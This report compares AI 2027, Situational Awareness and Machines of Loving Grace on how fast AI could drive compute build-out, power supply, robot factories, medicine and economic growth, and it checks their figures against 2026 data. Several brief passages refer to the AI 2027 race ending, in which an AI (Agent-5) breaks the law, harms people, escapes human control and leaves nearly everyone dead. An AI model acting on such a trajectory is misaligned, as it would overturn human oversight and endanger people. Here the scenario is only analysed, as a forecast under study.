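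The 2030 cluster would have the computing power of 100 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. At one kilowatt per H100, including cooling, it would draw 100 gigawatts. Over a year it would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of the 4,250 that the United States generates.

Aschenbrenner defends the spending with precedents. He expects investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, which would be about 3% of US GDP. In the 1840s, British railway companies invested a total of about 40% of British GDP over ten years, or 4% a year. But these precedents are comparable only to the amounts in the middle of his table. The $8 trillion for 2030 is nearly 30% of the US GDP figure he uses, although the money would come from all over the world. He says in a footnote that sums like this become plausible if AGI raises economic growth, so for 2030 he partly assumes the boom that the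 investment is supposed to produce.

He expects power to be a tighter limit than chips. Buyers might wait a year for chips, but land, permits and electricity take longer. His solution is natural gas. He calculates that 40 drilling rigs could sink the 1,200 wells needed for a 100-gigawatt cluster in ten months. His own rounded figures for gas per well and per gigawatt give about 1,440 wells with efficient power plants and 2,400 with simpler generators, which would take the same rigs 12 to 20 months, but this hardly weakens his case. As he says, getting enough turbines is harder, but he thinks $100 billion would pay for the gas plants and that the efficient kind takes about two years to build. He concludes that the barriers are "entirely self-made", meaning climate pledges, permits and environmental reviews.

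In 2024, AI used less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips. By 2030, AI would need four times TSMC's entire advanced capacity. Meeting that demand would take dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, plus more memory and packaging (the step that connects a chip to its memory), and could cost more than $1 trillion in total. Aschenbrenner worried that TSMC wouldn't attempt this expansion, because it expected AI demand to grow by only 50% a year.

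### How the build-up compares with 2026

Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 have held up well. AIgazine's *OpenAI Stargate Signals $300B AI Data Center Surge* describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as a 1-gigawatt facility costing $32 billion, with over 250 times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner had predicted 1 gigawatt, a cost in the tens of billions and 100 times the computing power. Stock Alarm, which sells tools to investors, puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies above $600 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but it is at least consistent with his figure of $500 billion for AI investment. The New Yorker's Stephen Witt, quoted in Prajan (2026), *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, credits him with predicting that AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defence budget by 2027, and writes that this has happened.

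Power is indeed a major constraint, but for a reason Aschenbrenner underrated. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 check of his forecasts, Dubach finds that the wait for the largest gas turbines has reached six years and that their makers had sold their output through 2027. A two-year construction schedule doesn't help a company that has to wait six years for the turbine. The queue exists because turbine makers have too few factories, not because of permits or climate pledges. The makers didn't foresee the demand or didn't trust it to last, and Aschenbrenner had a similar fear about TSMC. Robot factories would face the same problem on a larger scale, since even a buyer with unlimited money has to wait for a supplier's production line. The Information reports that power for the most ambitious data centres is arriving much more slowly than the announcements suggested.

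Aschenbrenner's forecast for the 2030 cluster looks far too large. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the power he forecast. Better chips explain part of the gap. Epoch AI finds that computing power per watt has been improving 1.34-fold a year, and at that rate his 100 million H100 equivalents would need only about 17 gigawatts by 2030. But Aschenbrenner had considered a breakthrough in efficiency and expected companies to use just as much electricity to get more computing, so a 9-gigawatt cluster would still fall clearly short of his forecast. Companies may also spread one training run over several sites, a possibility he named as a key uncertainty, and this would make it harder to say what counts as a single cluster.

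Aschenbrenner is more cautious about the whole US grid. In his introduction, he forecasts that American electricity production will grow by "tens of percent" by the end of the decade, which may well happen. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* counts over 80 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity that could open by 2030 and use over 800 terawatt-hours a year, about 19% of his baseline for US output. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* expects up to 1,000 terawatt-hours of extra digital demand by the early 2030s, or about 24%. These estimates cover what companies plan to build or might need, and turbine supply could delay much of it.

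That forecast is hard to reconcile with his table. If AI uses as much electricity in 2030 as the United States generated in 2024, and US generation grows by only a few tens of percent, most AI will have to run abroad. He acknowledges that some will, but insists that the most important clusters must be built in America, because he fears that dictatorships would otherwise steal or seize the AI. All the US data-centre capacity that CSIS counts would be smaller than his single trillion-dollar cluster.

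### What he has bet on since

Aschenbrenner's fund has bet heavily on these shortages. Arkolith's *Situational Awareness LP 13F holdings* lists the shares in the fund's regulatory filing for March 31, 2026, worth $3.9 billion. The largest holding, at 23%, was Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells let a data centre generate its own power without waiting for a grid connection. Next came Sandisk, which makes memory chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Several others were bitcoin miners, which already had sites with large power supplies and had begun hosting AI. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their power supplies.

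The same filing included options that would gain value if AI chip stocks fell. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reports that they covered shares worth $8.46 billion. The options themselves would have cost much less. They fit his view that power is scarcer than chips, but the fund may have held them only as protection against a general fall in AI stocks.

Aschenbrenner's fund lost 67% in July 2026. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, reported that the fund sold the investment firm Citadel the shares it had bought with borrowed money. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. AI shares fell partly over worries about huge capital spending and higher borrowing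 costs, which bears on Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that willingness to spend wasn't the limit on large clusters. The crash doesn't show that anything is physically impossible, but if investors stop paying for data centres, the build-up slows before superintelligence can help with it.

Aschenbrenner's largest private investment is in Anthropic, and Prajan notes that Aschenbrenner's wife is Amodei's chief of staff. So the two men's forecasts aren't independent evidence where they agree.

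Aschenbrenner's November letter makes bolder predictions about physical change than his 2024 essays did. According to 晓静's summary, he now expects full superintelligence in 2028, with AI helping to design chips and build chip factories from that year while robots gradually take over the construction and maintenance of data centres. He also thinks asteroid mining could become possible around 2030, which would make gold less scarce. The few years' delay seems to have shrunk, though robots gradually taking over some construction would be a much smaller change than factories doubling several times a year.

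One of his price forecasts points the other way. The letter suggests that by 2029 computing power could rent for $26 per kilowatt-hour of electricity used, while the market expects $1.66. Chips can stay that expensive only if supply falls far short of demand, so he is betting that the world still won't be able to build them fast enough a year after superintelligence arrives.

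## Machines of Loving Grace: fast science held back by the physical world and by people

In Machines of Loving Grace, Amodei says that once intelligence is plentiful, progress depends on whatever remains scarce. That could be chips, which Aschenbrenner bets will still be scarce after superintelligence arrives, but it could also be patients for a drug trial or time on a particle accelerator.

In Machines of Loving Grace, Dario Amodei rejects two opposite views. The first is that a superior intelligence would keep improving itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem within days. He objects that someone still has to build hardware and run experiments. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that smarter AI would add very little. He notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though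 he doubts they fully believe it. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster, especially if they could direct other people as well as think.

The truth could lie almost anywhere between those views, so Amodei proposes asking how much, and how soon, more intelligence would help with each task. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done if people apply more intelligence to it and change nothing else. Economists ask the same question about labour and capital. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. The returns to intelligence can be high for one step of a project and close to zero for the next. An AI might design a new alloy in an afternoon and then have to wait six months for a corrosion test.

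### Five limits on what intelligence can do

One of Amodei's five limits is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take a certain time however clever the experimenter is. Amodei says the same of hardware, materials science and anything that involves communicating with people. Scientists also often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next, so the waiting times add up. A large project such as curing cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't shorten. Of the five limits, this one bears most directly on factories, where builders wait for concrete to set and engineers run machines for months to learn which parts wear out.

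Sometimes a lack of data holds science back. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Other problems involve systems that are too complex to predict. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects will move under one another's gravity. Small errors in measuring their starting positions grow exponentially. If errors grew tenfold every week, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only three weeks. Amodei suspects that economies behave similarly, which is one reason he doubts that an AI could plan an economy.

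People's laws, habits and fears are also a limit. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of technologies that work well, such as nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. *AI 2027* seems to expect people to remove obstacles to factories more readily, since its governments willingly create the special economic zones before the AI has turned on anyone. The human limit also only holds for an AI that respects it. Amodei's forecast concerns AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people, while Agent-5 in *AI 2027* does neither.

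The last limit is physics. Nothing travels faster than light, chips become unreliable if engineers pack the transistors too densely, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Greater intelligence can't remove these limits, but they probably matter least over the next decade. The fast-growing plants and insects mentioned in *AI 2027* suggest that industry could speed up a great deal before reaching them.

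Amodei expects the other limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but less over time as it finds ways around them. AI might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. It might also help build instruments that collect missing data, improve the clinical trial system, or help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

This framework is hard to fault, but it is compatible with almost any forecast. Someone who thinks AI needs one year to get around the limits on manufacturing will expect something close to *AI 2027*, while someone who thinks it needs thirty will expect a fairly ordinary economy for a long time. Amodei says the key question is how fast it all happens and in what order. He answers it in most detail for biology.

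### A century of biology in a decade

Biologists have often been sceptical of AI because a program that analyses data can't improve poor data or collect more. Amodei replies that he means a virtual biologist that does everything a human one does. It would invent new methods and run experiments, either through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students.

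He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small number of major discoveries, about one a year. Most of his examples are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes, CRISPR gene editing and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take out a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack cancer.

Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Successful projects often had little money, so funding doesn't seem to be the main limit. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could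 work on them at the same time.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Well-known scientists attract money and good students, which helps them succeed again. Biologists worked out what CRISPR does in nature partly by noticing that it contains pieces of virus DNA, which they couldn't do until other researchers had sequenced enough viruses. Some of the 25 years was therefore spent waiting for data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself lists. It is also easy to remember the ideas that worked and forget the equally promising ones that failed in the laboratory.

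Amodei's central forecast is that biology and medicine will advance ten times faster for five to ten years, making 50 to 100 years' worth of progress. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views look inconsistent, because 1,000 years of progress in ten years and 100 years in one are both a hundredfold speed-up.

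Irreducible delay explains the difference. Suppose a new treatment needs four rounds of experiments, and each round takes nine months. It will take three years whether ten teams are working on treatments or ten thousand. But ten thousand teams could develop thousands of treatments at the same time and have them all ready after three years. Progress over a decade could then be enormous even though the first year produced almost nothing. AI might also choose experiments so well that two rounds were enough, which would halve the wait.

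Amodei relies on this "massive parallelism" without estimating how many laboratories it would need. Copying an AI is cheap, but each additional experiment needs equipment, materials and somebody to handle them. If a hundredfold speed-up took even ten times as many experiments, biologists would need about ten times today's laboratory capacity. The compressed 21st century therefore depends on a good deal of manufacturing, though far less than a robot economy would need.

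Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. Amodei blames bureaucracy for part of the delay, but he thinks a lot of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need many patients to tell such a small benefit from chance. That number falls roughly with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks it arguably should have taken about two. If a drug took about a year from start to finish and scientists needed only a few tries, they could succeed within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years.

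The vaccines were an unusually easy case, however, because so many people catch the disease in a pandemic that a trial soon shows whether a vaccine protects them. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to keep healthy people well for years before anyone could be sure it worked.

Amodei expects the compressed century to bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, an end to most cancer, effective cures for most genetic disease, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thinks most mental illness is probably curable on the same schedule. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and at that rate they would fall by 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100. He suggests that a reduction of 95% or more is possible, but at 2% a year that would take almost 150 years. It would therefore require more progress in treatment than a century of the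 current trend would bring.

The lifespan forecast is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei suggests that another doubling would continue the trend. But he acknowledges that most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, which is a different task from slowing ageing. He adds in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not know it yet, because they would still be waiting to see how long people live.

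### What 20% growth would do for poor countries

Amodei is less confident about economies than about medicine, because people and complexity limit an economy more than they limit a laboratory. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in developing countries. He thinks AI advisers might help governments match or beat the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. He adds another 10% for new technologies that spread on their own, as mobile phones did in Africa.

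He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in 5 to 10 years. The region starts at about $2,000 a head, so after t years of 20% growth, with no change in population, it would have

$2,000 × 1.20^t

or about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. But 20% is the growth of the whole economy, and the region's population is growing too. If it grows by 2.5% a year, an assumption close to its recent rate, output per head rises by 1.20 / 1.025, or about 17% a year.

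| Growth of the economy | Population growth | GDP per head after five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% | 2.5% | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10%, as in East Asia | 2.5% | $2,800 | $4,100 |

China's GDP per head is roughly $13,000. Sub-Saharan Africa would get close to that in ten years if its population stayed the same, and would take about twelve years if its population grew by 2.5% a year. Five years isn't nearly enough in either case.

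Amodei also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake current US GDP per person, which he puts at about $75,000. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies output by 6.2, so a country would have to start at about $12,100 per person to reach $75,000. China would reach that level, but India, which starts at roughly $2,700, would reach only about $17,000.

The two halves of the 20% may also overlap. East Asian countries grew quickly partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had, so their 10% includes some of the spread of technology that Amodei adds separately. They also grew by employing cheap labour in export factories. Amodei acknowledges that automation could make it harder for other countries to industrialise, and if robots did the factory work, a poor country could no longer grow this way. The growth scenario therefore depends on where the robots are and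 who owns them, which the essay barely discusses.

### Robots in an essay about something else

Amodei chose to write about other subjects, so his omission of robot factories doesn't mean he expects none. He also wanted to avoid a "sci-fi" tone, because he thinks it makes people take predictions less seriously, and a description of robots covering a desert with factories would have had that tone. In a footnote, he defends his relatively tame forecast by arguing that the pace he describes is already close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

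The essay's one prediction about physical work is that people are likely to keep a relative or even an absolute advantage in the physical world "for a significant time". People would have an absolute advantage if they still did the work better than machines. If machines did it better, but by a smaller margin than in other jobs, people would have only a relative advantage, and it could still make sense to pay them for it. Amodei therefore thinks the human economy may continue to make sense for a little while after powerful AI arrives, though not in the long run.

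This fits poorly with *AI 2027*, where robots match human dexterity within months of superintelligence, but the two accounts can be partly reconciled. Even 12 million new robots a year would be few in a world with more than 3 billion workers, so people would still have plenty of physical work for the first few years of such a boom.

### What he has said since 2024

Amodei still believes that physical limits slow progress, but he now seems to expect AI to overcome the limits on robots sooner. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that physical jobs might protect workers for a while, but he worried that it wouldn't be for long. In 2024 he had called the same period "significant". He pointed out that machines already do a lot of manufacturing and will soon do a lot of driving, and that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them.

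A month later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei whether powerful AI would solve robotics immediately. Amodei expected AI to become much better than people at designing robots and also better at controlling them, and suggested adding "another year or two" for this. He thought robots would then spread through the economy extremely fast but not infinitely fast. His answer was offhand, and the year or two covers developing better robots, not filling factories with them. Still, that delay is no longer than the few years Aschenbrenner allowed in 2024.

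Amodei's claim about growth has become broader. He wrote in January that Machines of Loving Grace had suggested sustained GDP growth of 10–20% a year. That essay gives 10% as East Asia's record and 20% as the dream scenario for developing countries, but no figure for the economy as a whole. In January he also wrote of a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade, whereas his 2024 forecast was about biology and medicine. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a century of growth would multiply it by 7.2, and doing that in ten years would take growth of 22% a year, which is roughly consistent with the top of his 10–20% range.

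The broader claim is harder to defend, because rich countries can't grow quickly by adopting what others have invented, as poor countries can. Amodei lists things that AI would speed up, including research, manufacturing and supply chains, but he doesn't show how they add up to growth of 10% or 20%. He gave the same range to Patel and said that growth wouldn't reach 300%, which is equivalent to the two doublings a year that Aschenbrenner considers quite possible. He also worried that growth might reach 50% in Silicon Valley and places connected to it, but be little higher than it is now elsewhere.

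His main explanation for the ceiling has shifted towards diffusion, the time people take to adopt a technology that already works. He told Patel that large companies were buying Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, much faster than they usually buy software, but months later than start-ups. Lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and managers have to explain it to thousands of programmers. Patel suspected that people blame diffusion when the real problem is that the AI can't do the job. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI ought to be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read a company's files in minutes and share what it learns with every copy of itself.

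Amodei agreed that current AI isn't yet a country of geniuses, but insisted that diffusion takes time even when a product works. In January he had written that start-ups might replace companies slow to adopt AI. A new software firm can do that quickly, but a new steelmaker would need a steelworks, so the speed of diffusion in physical industry depends largely on how fast plants can be built.

Amodei's spending decisions suggest that he believes what he says about delay. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's plans were more cautious than those of the largest cloud companies. Amodei told Patel that if Anthropic bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing power a year and its revenue was only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after powerful AI, or conceivably five. Turning down computing power is better evidence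 of his beliefs than an essay, although having done so also gives him a reason to defend them.

In the same interview he described a rapid physical build-up. He estimated that the AI industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this was roughly tripling every year, which would take it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. Running all year, that much capacity would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours, or 62% of what the United States generates. It is also nearly four times the 80 gigawatts of US capacity that CSIS counted for 2030, though his figure covers the whole industry. He was doing the sum in his head and extended the trend without asking who would make the turbines, though his own five limits give reason to ask.

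In medicine, Amodei has become more worried about regulators and more hopeful that AI can replace slow experiments. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that AI would overwhelm that process with far more drugs. He also wrote that AI simulation or analysis might soon replace many slow and expensive steps, such as some animal toxicity tests and part of the work of choosing a dose. In 2024 he had mentioned simulation as an especially optimistic possibility. In 2026 he also expected similar regulatory problems in energy and materials science, so his argument now covers at least two fields that matter to factories.

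He has also changed his emphasis on AI that improves AI. In 2024 he expected such self-improvement to affect the outside world less than people might imagine. In June 2026 he wrote that it might "supercharge" economic growth. In September he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He called for companies to slow down, and in November he proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Faster progress in AI doesn't contradict his 2024 argument, which was about how much difference smarter AI makes to everything else.

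In the September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", whereas in 2024 he had counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI. This may just be looser wording, but it makes the forecast easier to test. If approval still takes seven to eight years, any cure that enters the regulatory process after 2029 will miss even the ten-year deadline.

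## The three forecasts measured on one scale

Amodei's 5 to 10 years, Aschenbrenner's 30% a year and the yearly doubling in *AI 2027* are not directly comparable, because each figure starts from a different event and applies to a different part of the economy. The table uses only the original texts, not what the writers have said since.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Situational Awareness | Amodei, Machines of Loving Grace |
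|---|---|---|---|
| Event that starts the clock | Superintelligence, in December 2027 | AI that can do AI research, around 2027 | Powerful AI, at no particular date |
| Delay before factories make robots at scale | About a year | About a year to superintelligence, then perhaps a few more | Not discussed |
| Growth per year | 100%, or more with outside trade | 30%, "quite possibly" 300% or more | 20% |
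| Doubling time | A year or less | From 2.6 years down to 6 months or less | 3.8 years |
| Where the rate applies | Special economic zones in the US and China | The economy as a whole, unless regulation slows it | Developing countries |
| Who does the physical work | People whom AI instructs, then robots | People whom AI instructs, then robots | People and laboratory robots, which AI directs |
| Who plans | An AI, inside the zones | AIs direct the work, but the text describes no central planner | Markets and governments, with AI advisers |
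| Limit that binds first | Buying, assembling and moving equipment | Robot software, physical testing and building the first robots | The time experiments take |

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defined "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. Aschenbrenner's lowest figure is right at that threshold. Amodei's 20% is below it, and so is the 10–20% he gave for the whole economy in 2026. The zones in *AI 2027* grow much faster than 30%, but they are only part of the world economy, so their growth rate doesn't show whether the whole economy would pass the threshold.

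*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses US government data about what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. It assumes that machines do all the work but that technology otherwise stays as it is. Such an economy could double in about a year if it reinvested everything it made, or in about two years if people consumed a moderate share. Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year, which is between Aschenbrenner's lowest figure and the rate in *AI 2027*. The series also finds that today's economy would need several years to restructure for such growth, because it has too many services and too little mining and heavy manufacturing. That is closer to Aschenbrenner's timing, though superintelligent engineers might well improve on present-day methods.

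### Differences in how the figures are stated

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* helps to align its timeline with Amodei's, because its November 2027 section borrows his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for the AI that OpenBrain's leaders are arguing over. If powerful AI exists by then, Amodei's five-year mark falls in November 2032 and his ten-year mark in November 2037. Counting from the same November, robot production in the race ending reaches a million a month after thirteen months, and nearly everyone is dead in under three years. On the same scale, Aschenbrenner's robots would start building factories after roughly three to five years. Both robot booms would therefore begin within the period Amodei writes about, and his essay doesn't deny that they could.

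The intervals are also uncertain. In the story, AI goes during 2027 from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything. The *AI 2027* team thinks this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Five years would use up half of Amodei's decade before any car factory was converted.

The three also differ in whether they describe what the writer hopes for or what he expects. Aschenbrenner presents his 30% as a forecast, and *AI 2027* is a forecast too, though a fast one. Amodei calls his 20% a "dream scenario", so it isn't his estimate of what will happen. It also isn't a limit on what factories could do, because his best outcome isn't the fastest one. He thinks society could hardly absorb a faster pace than the one he describes, and the fastest growth in *AI 2027* comes after people have lost control.

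The rates also apply to different places. Poor countries would grow partly by catching up, while the zones would grow by making more machines. An African economy could grow by 20% in the same year that a zone in Nevada doubled in size.

*AI 2027* and *Machines of Loving Grace* also disagree less about planning than they seem to. Amodei is somewhat sceptical that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem" of whether a central planner could know enough about costs and people's wants to do without market prices. But the AI-planned zones in *AI 2027* are more like a very large company than a country. They hire, raise money and buy equipment outside, so the planner can still see market prices. Most of what they make is more manufacturing capacity, and it is easier to work out how many motors a factory needs than which films people will want to watch. Amodei also reports an objection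 from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who told him that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

### What they agree on

Aschenbrenner also expects AI to compress a century of science and technology into less than a decade. This is about the same speed-up as Amodei's compressed 21st century, but Aschenbrenner applies it to every field. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI estimates in February 2028 that it could advance civilisation "by decades in a year or two" if the government and companies deployed it aggressively. If that means thirty years of progress in two, the speed-up is fifteenfold, compared with Amodei's tenfold. Research therefore goes at least ten times as fast as it does now in all three forecasts. They differ much more over how soon the results reach the physical economy.

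They also agree that people directed by AI would do the work at first. In both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, AI directs human workers before robots take over. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* makes AI-directed human labour the first of its three phases, followed by fully autonomous robot factories. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes ordering materials, giving people directions and running experiments through them. AI-directed labour could begin almost at once because it needs no new robots, but it can't compound for long because an economy can't manufacture more workers.

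### Ten years at each rate

The gaps between the growth rates are small at first and enormous later. The table starts every economy at 1 and keeps its growth rate constant:

| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Amodei's dream scenario) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner's lowest figure) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 100% (the zones in *AI 2027*, without trade) | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
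| 300% (two doublings a year, which Aschenbrenner thinks quite possible) | 4 | 64 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

A thousandfold rise in ten years makes no sense as a forecast of national GDP. If electricity use grew in step with output, the United States would need about 500 terawatts. Solar panels covering the entire country would supply about 390, assuming average sunshine of 200 watts per square metre and panels that convert a fifth of it. An economy could use less electricity for each dollar of output, but probably not hundreds of times less while mostly building factories.

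*AI 2027* doesn't predict this for any country. Its yearly doubling describes a robot sector that starts small, and the value of a robot's work gives a rough idea of how small. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that a humanoid robot working nearly around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year. If the zones had five million such robots by the end of 2028, their work would be worth $1.3 trillion a year, or about 1% of world output.

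Suppose, then, that the robot sector is 1% of the world economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3.5%. With total output at the start set to 100, the next ten years look like this:

| Years after the start | Robot sector | Everything else | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 106 | 7% |
| 4 | 16 | 114 | 15% |
| 6 | 64 | 122 | 37% |
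| 8 | 256 | 130 | 67% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 140 | 88% |

World growth is in Amodei's range of 10–20% in the fourth and fifth years and passes Aschenbrenner's 30% in the seventh. Over the decade, the world economy grows 11.6-fold, an average of 28% a year. If the robot sector started at 0.1% instead, the average would be 9%. A single robot boom could therefore produce growth close to any of the three forecasts, depending on the sector's starting size and the year of measurement.

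This simplified calculation holds prices fixed, although robot-made goods would become much cheaper, and assumes that the robot sector never runs short of anything. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between 20%, 30% and 100% comes from measuring different things.

### Do the figures in AI 2027 fit together?

*AI 2027* gives several figures for the speed of the build-up but doesn't check them against one another. The sums below are this report's own, based on those figures.

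An appendix to *AI 2027* puts the acceleration in economic growth at about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. Its baseline is an economy that doubles every 20 years, so one order of magnitude faster would mean doubling in two years, and two orders of magnitude would mean doubling in 0.2 years. For 1.5 orders of magnitude, the doubling time is

20 years / 10^1.5 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

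This fits well with the doubling time of a year or less in the main text.

The oceans are harder to explain. In the race ending, the zones make a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and by early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and "large parts of the ocean". That leaves about 14 months. If production doubles yearly, it reaches

1 million × 2^(14/12) = 2.2 million robots a month

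The faster doubling time helps only a little:

| Doubling time | Robots a month by early 2030 | Robots built in those 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.2 million | 22 million |
| 7.6 months | 3.6 million | 28 million |
| 6 weeks | about 1 billion | about 2 billion |

Oceans cover about 361 million square kilometres. If "large parts" means just a tenth of that area, 22 million robots would amount to fewer than one per square kilometre. *AI 2027* notes that the United States already builds about a million cars a month, and the country still has enough space for them.

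A thousandfold rise in production over the 14 months would take ten doublings, or one every six weeks. That would be 2.2 orders of magnitude faster than today's growth instead of 1.5. Even that rise might not be enough to fill a tenth of the ocean, which has room for about 86 million factories with the floor area of Tesla's Shanghai plant. The zones would need to start with 86,000 such factories at the end of 2028.

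Several things could explain the discrepancy. Solar panels and floating factories take up much more area than robots, so robots are a poor measure of it. The machines could also get much larger, or "filled up" might mean that the robot economy has claimed the space without covering it. The most natural explanation is that the doubling time keeps shrinking. AI 2027 says in an appendix that a robot economy might eventually double in a few weeks, and describes hypothetical artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. But growth at the algae's speed would be about four orders of magnitude faster than today's, and AI 2027 claims an increase of only 1.5 orders of magnitude.

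Production in the slowdown ending does rise about as fast as the oceans would require, doubling every five or six weeks in early 2028. But there OpenBrain is converting existing car plants, and there are no floating factories to convert. A yearly doubling would still be remarkable, and it is the fairer claim to test because AI 2027 supports it with evidence, including the rough weight calculation for Tesla's plant, but gives no comparable estimate for the oceans.

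### Four disagreements that remain

The texts disagree about more than definitions, most clearly in medicine, where two of them date the same result. The race ending of *AI 2027* has cures for most diseases by late 2029, about two years after superintelligence. Amodei allows 5 to 10 years for similar progress. He also thinks that copying a person's mind into software is probably more than ten years away even with powerful AI. In the race ending, robots scan the brains of the dead in mid-2030 and store the copies for possible revival. This comparison is less exact, because storing a scan is easier than running it as a mind. The two texts differ here on how much greater intelligence can shorten experiments and engineering.

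The forecasts also differ on how fast robots and factories could produce more of themselves. *AI 2027* gives about a year. The growth rates in *Situational Awareness* would allow anything from 2.6 years to a few months, and *Machines of Loving Grace* gives no figure. The answer depends on measurable quantities, such as how long a steelworks takes to build and how much of its output an economy can spare for building more steelworks.

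Even if the robot sector doubles every year, slow tasks elsewhere may hold back the economy as a whole. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 300% a year is quite possible, while Amodei has ruled it out. *AI 2027* calls GDP growth "stratospheric" in mid-2028, several months before the zones reach a million robots a month. If a robot sector starts at 1% of the world economy and doubles, it adds only about one percentage point to growth in the first year, so nearly all of this boom would have to come from software, advice and other work on computers. That is possible only if computer work can raise total output enormously while farms, hospitals and building sites still run at close to their old speed.

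Finally, the build-up needs political permission. Governments grant it readily in *AI 2027*, but Aschenbrenner expects regulation to hold back much of the economy, and Amodei counts laws and public fears among his five limits. A country that refused to create special economic zones could keep its growth low even if its engineers knew how to double a robot economy every year.

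## Whether more intelligence can shorten experiments and engineering

AI 2027 depicts cures for most diseases about two years after superintelligence, while Amodei allows 5 to 10 years for similar progress. Much of the gap is due to the irreducible delay Amodei expects from experiments and new hardware, which provide information that nobody could work out by logic. He writes that fitting a century of progress into one year would require a lot to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories.

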